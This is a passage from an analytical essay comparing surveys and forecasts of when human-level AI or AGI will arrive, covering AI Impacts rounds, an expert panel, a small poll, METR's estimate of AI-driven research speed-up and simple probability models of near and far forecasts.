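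Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Of all the surveys, this one has the strongest design for detecting a change of mind, because it compares the same people's answers over time. Their aggregate date for an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that researchers had come to expect a later date. But there is no sign that they were moving their dates closer, even though AI first beat the best Go players and began to write fluent paragraphs in those years.

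The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) was less stable than the one for HLMI. In 2016, the aggregate forecast gave an even chance of FAOL within about 120 years, by the late 2130s. In 2022, it gave an even chance by 2164, more than twenty years later, while the HLMI date stayed about the same. The HLMI and FAOL forecasts came from the same kinds of researchers. Taken alone, the FAOL forecasts would have suggested that AI researchers were losing confidence shortly before ChatGPT's release.

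### The fall from 2060 to 2042

In the October 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the forecast from little more than a year before. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys.

Part of the fall might come from a change in who was surveyed rather than a change of opinion. AI Impacts widened its pool from two venues to six for 2023, which brought in people from other parts of AI. It found that the wider pool gave similar answers on existential risk, which is mildly reassuring but isn't evidence about dates. The next round is a better check because it used the same six venues, and its HLMI date was earlier again.

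AI Impacts ran that fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, although the organisation's website calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business site, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and removed people invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

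The even-chance date for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. For FAOL it was 2098, 18 years earlier. The gap between the two dates shrank from 69 years to 56, but according to Portfolio the survey team is still unsure why the dates are so far apart.

The two forms of the HLMI question differed by 17 years in 2023, so 2042 is not a precise estimate of when researchers expect HLMI. The five-year fall between rounds is more trustworthy, because the team averaged the same two forms each time, and a bias that pushes both rounds in one direction largely cancels out. A bigger worry is that the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If sceptics were the ones who stopped replying, the date would have come forward even if no one had changed their mind. But the FAOL date also came forward, and both dates had also moved earlier in the previous round, so I think a real change of opinion is more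 likely.

The survey team believes the sample also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner, as their chief executives' public forecasts suggest, 2042 is somewhat late as a summary of the whole field's expectations. The estimate was also 21 months old when AI Impacts published it.

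### An expert panel in 2026

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists, along with a separate group of superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

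The panel's definition of AGI is unusually specific. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is easier than HLMI in two respects, since it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than the person. (A footnote in the same post describes the bar as "top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile.)

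The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is therefore conditional, and anyone who quotes it as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance makes AGI sound closer than the panel does. To remove the condition, one multiplies each chance by 80%:

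| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate, because the medians of two separate questions may come from different people, but the true date is unlikely to be near 2050.

The panel's overall median of about 2057 is fifteen years later than the HLMI date from December 2024, although the panel answered later and about an event that is easier in some ways. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who publish on machine learning. Half the AI Impacts answers come from the fixed-probabilities form, which tends to produce earlier dates, and AI Impacts never first asks respondents whether the event will happen at all. The comparison can't separate these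 causes, so it doesn't show that experts moved their dates later between 2024 and 2026. The experts had raised their expectations on the only question the institute had repeated from its first wave, which was about AI's impact by 2040.

The panel's forecasts for a nearer milestone already looked too cautious before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May that year. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Software is one of the few areas where the forecasts were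 specific enough to check so soon, though a model could do very well on software tasks and still not meet the panel's definition of AGI, which covers every desk job.

### Forecasting a vote

The panel is asked to forecast whether most panelists will vote that AGI exists. The institute uses such questions because there is no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived, and a panel's verdict at least provides an answer. Readers can easily mistake this kind of forecast for something else, as a dispute over an earlier LEAP question shows.

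That question described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each as the closest match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out that panelists had predicted a share of votes. The institute agreed and corrected both the report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

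The correction matters because a panelist whose expected share for "rapid" is 23% could put the probability of a majority choosing it in 2030 anywhere from zero to about 46%. The probability is zero if the panelist is certain that opinion will split, with 23% choosing "rapid" and the rest something else. It is 23% if the panelist is sure that everybody will agree, and sees a 23% chance that they all choose "rapid". It is about 46% if the panelist is sure that either a bare majority or nobody will choose "rapid", since half of 46% is 23%.

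Panelists were to choose the closest match, which could still be wrong in many details, so even a majority for "rapid" wouldn't mean that the scenario had come true.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the first problem, since panelists estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree. The 80% is a real probability, but of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI's arrival. Panelists could take years to recognise a system that already met the definition, in which case the forecast dates would be later than the arrival of AGI. An impressive release could also persuade them to agree too early. The question also relies on there being a panel to vote as late as 2099, when few of its present members will be alive.

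The size of the difference depends on how much experts will disagree about whether AI has met the definition. For a definition as detailed as LEAP's, the disagreement might last only a year or two, which would hardly matter for a median of 2050. For a looser definition, it could last much longer, and there are signs that it has already begun.

### The October 2026 poll

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it could not be achieved. Two thirds of the respondents thus said AGI already existed or was at most five years away, far earlier than anything else in the record.

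The poll is weak evidence for several reasons, of which its small size matters least. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 22.3% result would be about eight points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. A larger problem is that people qualified if they had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints. That population is enormous and loosely defined, whereas the AI Impacts surveys start from a list of everyone who published at particular venues.

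The definition of AGI matters more. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. LEAP's definition requires a system to beat nine out of ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A researcher judging the same models could consistently tell Cybernews that AGI exists and tell LEAP that it won't arrive before 2040. The 22.3% therefore partly reflects how respondents interpreted "a wide range".

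As in Etzioni's poll, respondents chose a single answer, so the results don't give a ten-year probability. Playtech also reports that 52.4% thought AGI still needs a fundamental discovery. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 of those who said this also said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. Some may expect the discovery soon, but anyone who said that AGI already exists and still needs a discovery used a different definition of AGI for each question.

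In the press report *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) interprets the poll as a sign that unease about AI's pace has spread well beyond safety campaigners. That may be true, but a poll of 103 people can't establish it when it's unclear what population they represent.

One comparison partly survives these objections. In 2016 none of Etzioni's eighty Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9% said superintelligence already exists and 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, so more than a quarter chose ten years or less, even without counting the answers in between. The Fellows were senior and the Cybernews respondents may not have been, and the definitions differ slightly. Still, the difference between none and a quarter is too large to be due to chance, and it is in the same direction as the AI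 Impacts surveys.

### Which end of the curve moved

In calendar years, the median forecast for HLMI moved much more than the forecast for a 10% chance. From 2016 to 2023, the median moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047. The year of a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2029 and then back to 2027, ending two years later than it began. By December 2024, the median had moved another five years earlier, to 2042, for a total of 19 years.

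*AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), an overview of twenty surveys that AI Impacts has kept updating, puts the 10% dates from before 2016 in the 2020s and those from after 2016 mostly in the 2030s. This might suggest that near-term expectations receded, but some of the shift comes from methods like the one Zhang and colleagues used, and some from the passage of time. A 10% date of 2027 given in 2023 is later than one of 2025 given in 2016, but it implies a wait of four years rather than nine.

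Counted in years from the survey, the whole curve contracted from 2016 to 2023. The wait for a 10% chance fell by more than half, and the wait for a 50% chance fell by nearly half, from 45 years to 24. Respondents' direct answers show a similar change over a longer period. In 2012–13 the median respondent expected to wait about 10 years for a 10% chance, 27 for a 50% chance and 62 for a 90% chance. In 2023 the respondents who got the same form of question gave 5, 20 and 50 years, though the event was harder. The wait for a 10% chance shrank the most in proportion.

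It is tempting to infer that the gap between the ten-year and hundred-year probabilities must have narrowed. A simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose HLMI has the same chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the median is *m* years away, then

*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

This fits the 2023 aggregate surprisingly well. With *m* = 24 the curve reaches 10% after 3.6 years and 20% after 7.7, and the published curve passes those levels in 2027 and 2031. It fits 2016 less well, since it reaches 10% after 7 years instead of 9 and so makes the ten-year probability a few points too high. For the four rounds it gives:

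| Round | Years to the median | Ten-year probability | Hundred-year probability | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 14% | 79% | 64 |
| 2022 | 38 | 17% | 84% | 67 |
| 2023 | 24 | 25% | 94% | 69 |
| 2024 | 18 | 32% | 98% | 66 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded probabilities. The ten-year probability more than doubled, but the gap hardly changed because the hundred-year probability rose by a similar amount. In this model, as the median gets closer, the hundred-year probability rises faster than the ten-year one until the median is 27 years away, when the gap is widest at about 70 points. After that, the ten-year probability rises faster and the gap narrows. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast median moved from more than 27 years away to less. The gap would shrink to 50 points if the median were ten years away, and to 25 if it were five.

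The hundred-year column is much less reliable than the ten-year one because this model, like the gamma curves, assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive. LEAP's questions don't assume this, and the answers still show a wide gap between the near and distant dates. A smooth curve through the panel's dates puts the overall chance of AGI at roughly 13% by 2036 and 80% before 2100, a difference of about 67 points, though 2100 is somewhat less than a century away.

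For full automation of labor, the gap widens under the same model. In 2023 the median forecast was 93 years away, which implies a 7% chance within ten years and a 53% chance within a hundred, a gap of about 45 points. By December 2024 it was 74 years away, which implies 9% and 61%, a gap of about 52 points. Researchers had become more confident that machines would eventually be able to do every job, but most of the added probability fell beyond the next ten years.

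## Why researchers expect general intelligence soon, later or never

Researchers who expect general intelligence in 2027 have access to the same published test results as those who expect it after 2100. The two groups disagree about how much work remains and whether AI can do enough of it to shorten the wait. The second question became pressing on 5 November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Every survey discussed so far predates that report.

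### AI that works on AI

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement, or RSI. If a company can hand a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at the work and takes on more of it, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

The loop could shorten the wait a little or enormously, depending on whether the speed-up keeps growing. As an invented example, suppose research already runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time researchers cover what used to be two years of progress. If a milestone lies *D* years away at the old pace, then

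wait = (1 − 2^(−*D*/2)) / ln 2 years

However large *D* is, the wait never exceeds about 1.44 years. This is an intelligence explosion with no limit on the pace. A real laboratory might run short of chips long before that, so the table includes a case where the pace stops rising at three times its original level.

| Distance at the old pace | Pace stays at double | Pace rises to triple, then stops | Pace keeps rising |
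|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 6.8 years | 1.4 years |

The strength of the feedback hardly matters to someone who thinks AGI is four years of ordinary work away, because AGI is close in any case. It matters more to someone who thinks the work would take twenty years, because it determines whether they expect AGI in 2028 or in the mid-2030s.

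METR's evidence comes from four researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports their estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They had test scores for every Anthropic model, including three unreleased ones that were better than anything public. Rodriguez explains that the scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

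Outsiders can't check that 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but was vaguer about the size of the effect, saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

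*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited coding agents for that acceleration, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same gain from the same kind of training a year later.

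This is a good objection, and it also weakens METR's argument that a one-off cause couldn't explain a lasting speed-up. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, and it began without much help from agents. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace has doubled once and there is no particular reason to expect it to double again, which is the case shown in the "stays at double" column of the table. METR may have had a good answer in the redacted pages.

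### The forecasts of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. It treated METR's report as its single biggest reason to bring its dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, and both differ from the surveys' HLMI:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.
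- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group also describes it as able to automate all white-collar work.

All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. For both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

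They start from an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which they derive from METR's two estimates. One way to get this number is to treat AI and everything else as separate multipliers of 2^0.8 (about 1.74) and 2^0.2 (about 1.15), whose product is 2. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model.

A result that surprising could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.3^0.8, or about 1.23. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so a result at the low end of METR's range would not be very surprising.

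Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to software research from each extra point on an index of AI benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
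| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The close agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on one company's data and several use the same METR estimate. If Anthropic's pace has been mismeasured, most of the dates are wrong. The research-taste method assumes no further acceleration, so it partly answers nostalgebraist. Even a one-off doubling of the pace would bring SAR by the end of 2027, provided that AI's research taste is already close to that of good human researchers and keeps improving at a steady rate. The disagreement then shifts from how fast AI is progressing to how far it still has to go.

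These forecasts also change quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had barely changed. By November, Eli Lifland's median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. A simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, but Kwa published it in February, well before the new evidence. Small changes in an assumed rate of acceleration can move such dates by years.

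Thezvi thinks the group is broadly right but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, however, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His timeline seems more defensible on the public evidence than a firm prediction of 2027, and it is still far earlier than the HLMI date in any survey of published researchers.

### A sudden fall in loss

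A second piece of evidence appeared later in November. Before a company teaches a language model to follow instructions or solve problems, it pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 to choosing between about two.

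In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

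Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

Pachocki also suggests that AI could set off an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it has in mathematics. One reason to agree is that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and a model that tries thousands of ideas might find more of them. But the comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing a new training method may take an expensive training run. Pachocki concedes that his field relies more on experiments.

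The seven-fold figure doesn't mean that AI progressed seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separated them. GPT-5.2 was much better almost entirely because of later training and reasoning, neither of which this measure captures. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about later training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. AI therefore improved rapidly during a slow stretch of the graph, and a steep stretch might exaggerate how much progress sped up. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

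The steep stretch also doesn't show much feedback so far. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a plausible history in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated human research to a model released around March 2026, close to the bend in the graph. After that, OpenAI could quickly use computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. On this account, much of the fall came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. But Pachocki adds that AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the latest models, so the next few points on the curve should be better evidence about feedback than the ones METR fitted.

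### Statements from the laboratories

Some laboratory leaders have believed for longer than most forecasters that general intelligence is near. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as the only official AGI date from an AI company and doubts that Anthropic will meet it.

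Recent statements focus more on AI speeding up its own development than on when general intelligence will arrive. According to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and that he expected more acceleration over the following year.

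These people see unreleased models and how their own staff use them, which outsiders don't. But "AI helps us build AI" can mean anything from a coding assistant to a laboratory with no human researchers, and it could be true for a long time before anyone builds AGI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to its research.

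Both sides can use these numbers. The success rate on real work doubled within seven months, and an optimist can reasonably ask how high it will be in another seven. But an agent that fails at more than half of the tasks a person finishes in a morning is still some way from being so capable that those running a laboratory would choose to do without human researchers.

### Reasons to expect it later this century

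The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't expect AGI by 2040, but few on the panel seem to expect AI to stall. Asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, a "technology of the century", and another 35% chance that it would rank higher still, alongside agriculture or even the rise of humans. These forecasts suggest that AI could well change the world without meeting a strict definition of AGI.

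One reason to expect general intelligence later is that AI systems are still unreliable. By May 2026 the best result on METR's measure of software task length had reached about sixteen hours. Marcus stresses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this is for a 50% success rate. The figure for the same model, Mythos, was just over three hours at 80%. Even with an 80% success rate on each task, the chance of finishing a job made up of ten such tasks is only about 11% (0.8^10) if failing any one of them ruins the job.

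The best reply is that agents can check their work and try again. An agent loses a few minutes when its program fails a test, and with enough attempts an unreliable system can give reliable results. This works well in programming and mathematics, which is partly why progress there has been so fast. It works much less well on tasks that have no such tests.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. Work in an actual workplace is more open-ended. The goal may change halfway through, the task may depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

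In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters have mistaken performance on benchmarks for performance on real work. According to OpenAI's October figures, its agents had a 50% chance of completing real tasks of roughly three hours, while METR's benchmark had already put the equivalent length at about sixteen hours in May. Naam finds that the gap between real work and the projections is widening, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

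This is the strongest evidence against a 2027 date, because the feedback loop depends on automating AI research. The loop could still exist, since agents could speed up research a good deal by doing only the short tasks, leaving people free for the long ones. But SAR requires agents to do the long tasks too, including deciding what is worth trying.

Measurements are becoming less helpful. METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved too many of the hardest tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

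Physical work is a third reason, though how much it matters depends on the definition. HLMI requires robots that can care for patients and fix pipes, while the panel's AGI only has to do desk work. A person who thinks such robots will take decades could consistently expect superhuman AI researchers in 2028 and HLMI in 2050. People who expect strong feedback would answer that thousands of superhuman researchers could solve robotics quickly. Perhaps they could, but the feedback is weakest where research depends on more than thinking. Robots learn from physical trials in real time, and simulation helps only where it is accurate.

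Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The early part of the forecast relies on current trends, which feedback might speed up. The middle allows for specific obstacles, such as poor memory, a shortage of computing power around 2028, or a lack of training data at the top of the human range. The remaining 25% is mostly an allowance for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". Forecasters who give AGI a substantial chance of arriving late often have no particular obstacle in mind.

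### A century or more, or never

Brooks is the best-known advocate of a very late date. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked leading researchers to name the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Brooks said 2200, the latest date in the book. Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest, 2029.

Brooks's median date for AGI was 182 years away, so he gave it less than an even chance within a century. He therefore shared the familiar pattern's low probability for ten years but not its high probability for a hundred. His date applies to AGI as he defined it, which requires an agent that operates in the world much as a living being does. Groundbreaking mathematics and a week of unsupervised programming count for little under that definition, so progress in late 2026 is weaker evidence against him than it might seem. It does count against anyone who expected the purely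 intellectual parts to take a century as well.

A much larger group doubts the current methods rather than the date. In March 2025 the AAAI, whose Fellows Etzioni had polled, published a panel report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered the report's survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Journalists and sceptics often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far away, but the question didn't include a date. A respondent might expect the missing idea next year. The term "current approaches" is also unclear. If it means training larger models on more text, the 76% were arguably right about the period just before the survey, when most of OpenAI's progress came from other kinds of training. Marcus, a longtime critic of pure scaling, credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters.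 But if companies keep adding whatever is missing, AGI could arrive within ten years even if scaling alone isn't enough.

The AAAI result supports a wide spread of dates. Engineers can often estimate roughly how long it will take to scale up a method that works, but nobody can say much about when a new idea will come. Researchers who think AGI needs a new idea should therefore be less certain of any date, near or far, than those who think it only needs existing methods to be scaled up.

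### Why the groups disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when the events are set beside the dates.

| Source | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
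| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at desk work | about 2057 |
| Brooks, 2018 | An agent much like a living being | 2200 |

Forecasters expect the narrowest event first and the most demanding one last. But definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts, since the panel's desk-work AGI should be easier than HLMI but is forecast fifteen years later. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI, a milestone close to the panel's, a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only a 20% chance by 2039, so some of these forecasters must be badly wrong.

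Selection explains some of the rest. People join an AI safety organisation largely because they already think powerful AI may be near and dangerous, whereas AI Impacts invites published authors. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world, in which two of the most quoted people are married to each other. When several of its members move their forecasts earlier in the same month, they are often responding to the same report and to one another. The opposite selection probably happens in universities, where someone who thinks language models are a dead end has good reason to stay and work on an alternative.

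AI companies can have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. They raise money on the promise of powerful AI, which gives their leaders a reason to say it is close. But Anthropic has also committed to having strict security and monitoring in place by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one, which gave it a reason to play down the speed-up. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that threshold. METR's estimate for October was about two years' progress in one, mostly thanks to AI, which put the company close to the threshold or over it. METR also has an interest in the answer, since it depends on companies for access, and few sources would remain if readers discounted all that do.

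Access to information may matter more than either. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey don't work at a leading laboratory and judge AI mainly by public models. When METR added Anthropic's unreleased models to the graph, the acceleration became much clearer. Insiders have better evidence about the next year, but it is less clear that they know more about the next fifty years, which depend on problems no laboratory has reached yet.

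### Premises for a low near and a high far probability

A person can hold both a low ten-year and a high hundred-year probability for quite ordinary reasons. Suppose this person thinks that current methods will probably fall short, that AGI is possible, and that research will continue. Let *q* be the chance that current methods are enough. If they are, AGI has a 75% chance of arriving within ten years and is certain to arrive within a hundred. If they aren't, someone first has to make a discovery, which takes *τ* years on average and could come in any year with equal chance, and then engineers need ten years to build on it. Then

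*P*(10) = 0.75*q*

*P*(100) = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*^(−90/*τ*))

The numbers below are illustrative.

| View | *q* | *τ* | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are probably enough | 80% | 30 years | 60% | 99% |
| A discovery is probably missing | 20% | 30 years | 15% | 96% |
| A very deep discovery is almost certainly missing | 2% | 300 years | 2% | 27% |

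Only the middle view gives the familiar pattern. It combines doubt about current methods with confidence in future researchers, and plenty of academics seem to hold both. Some doubt about whether AGI is possible barely changes the hundred-year probability. If the person in the middle row thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the missing discovery doesn't exist, that probability falls only to 88%.

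The middle view also assumes that people will make the missing discovery at the usual human pace, which was easy to take for granted in 2016. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 or 2028 should shorten both the thirty-year search and the ten years of engineering, which moves much of the probability of AGI into the first decade. Someone who still gives AGI only a 15% chance within ten years has to believe that AI will remain a poor judge of which ideas are worth trying, or that the discovery depends on slow experiments.

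## What the gap can and cannot show

A forecaster who doubts current methods but has confidence in future researchers may for that reason alone give a low probability for ten years and a high one for a hundred. But even a forecaster with no opinion about AI research can have a gap between the two, because the longer period includes the first ten years and ninety more. The gap can be evidence of bias only if it differs from the gap that the extra ninety years would produce anyway.

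### A gap without any bias

The simplest assumption is that the event has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. Suppose that chance adds up to 10% over ten years. There is then a 90% chance of still waiting after one decade, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after two, and so on, which gives

*P*(100) = 1 − (1 − *P*(10))^10 = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The gap between this forecaster's two probabilities is 55 percentage points, but neither is an overestimate or an underestimate if the yearly chance is constant and the forecaster has its value right.

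The 2023 aggregate forecast for HLMI is close to what a constant yearly chance would give. If the probability is 10% within 4 years, a constant yearly chance makes it 47% within 24 years, and the reported figure was 50%. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) fits even better. Grace and colleagues reported a 10% probability within 14 years. With a constant yearly chance, the probability would reach 50% after about 92 years, and they reported 93.

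A constant chance fits the curves less well further out. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the average curve for HLMI reaches 80% only in 2110, when a constant chance would give 90%. The curve for FAOL reaches 80% in 2843, about six centuries later than it would with a constant chance. On the published curve, the hundred-year probability of HLMI is therefore probably a little above 80%, and the gap is closer to 60 points than to the 70 implied by a constant chance.

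The typical answers differ from a constant yearly chance in the opposite direction. The median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI were 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. A constant yearly chance that gives 10% at 5 years would give only 34% at 20 and 65% at 50. These respondents seem to think the yearly chance will rise, which makes sense if the last step of the work can't be taken until several others are done.

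Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explored both complications for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know what someone should believe who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI. The simplest version treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* failures in a row, the next trial has a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). Multiplying the chances of continued failure gives

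*P*(*t*) = *t* / (*n* + 1 + *t*)

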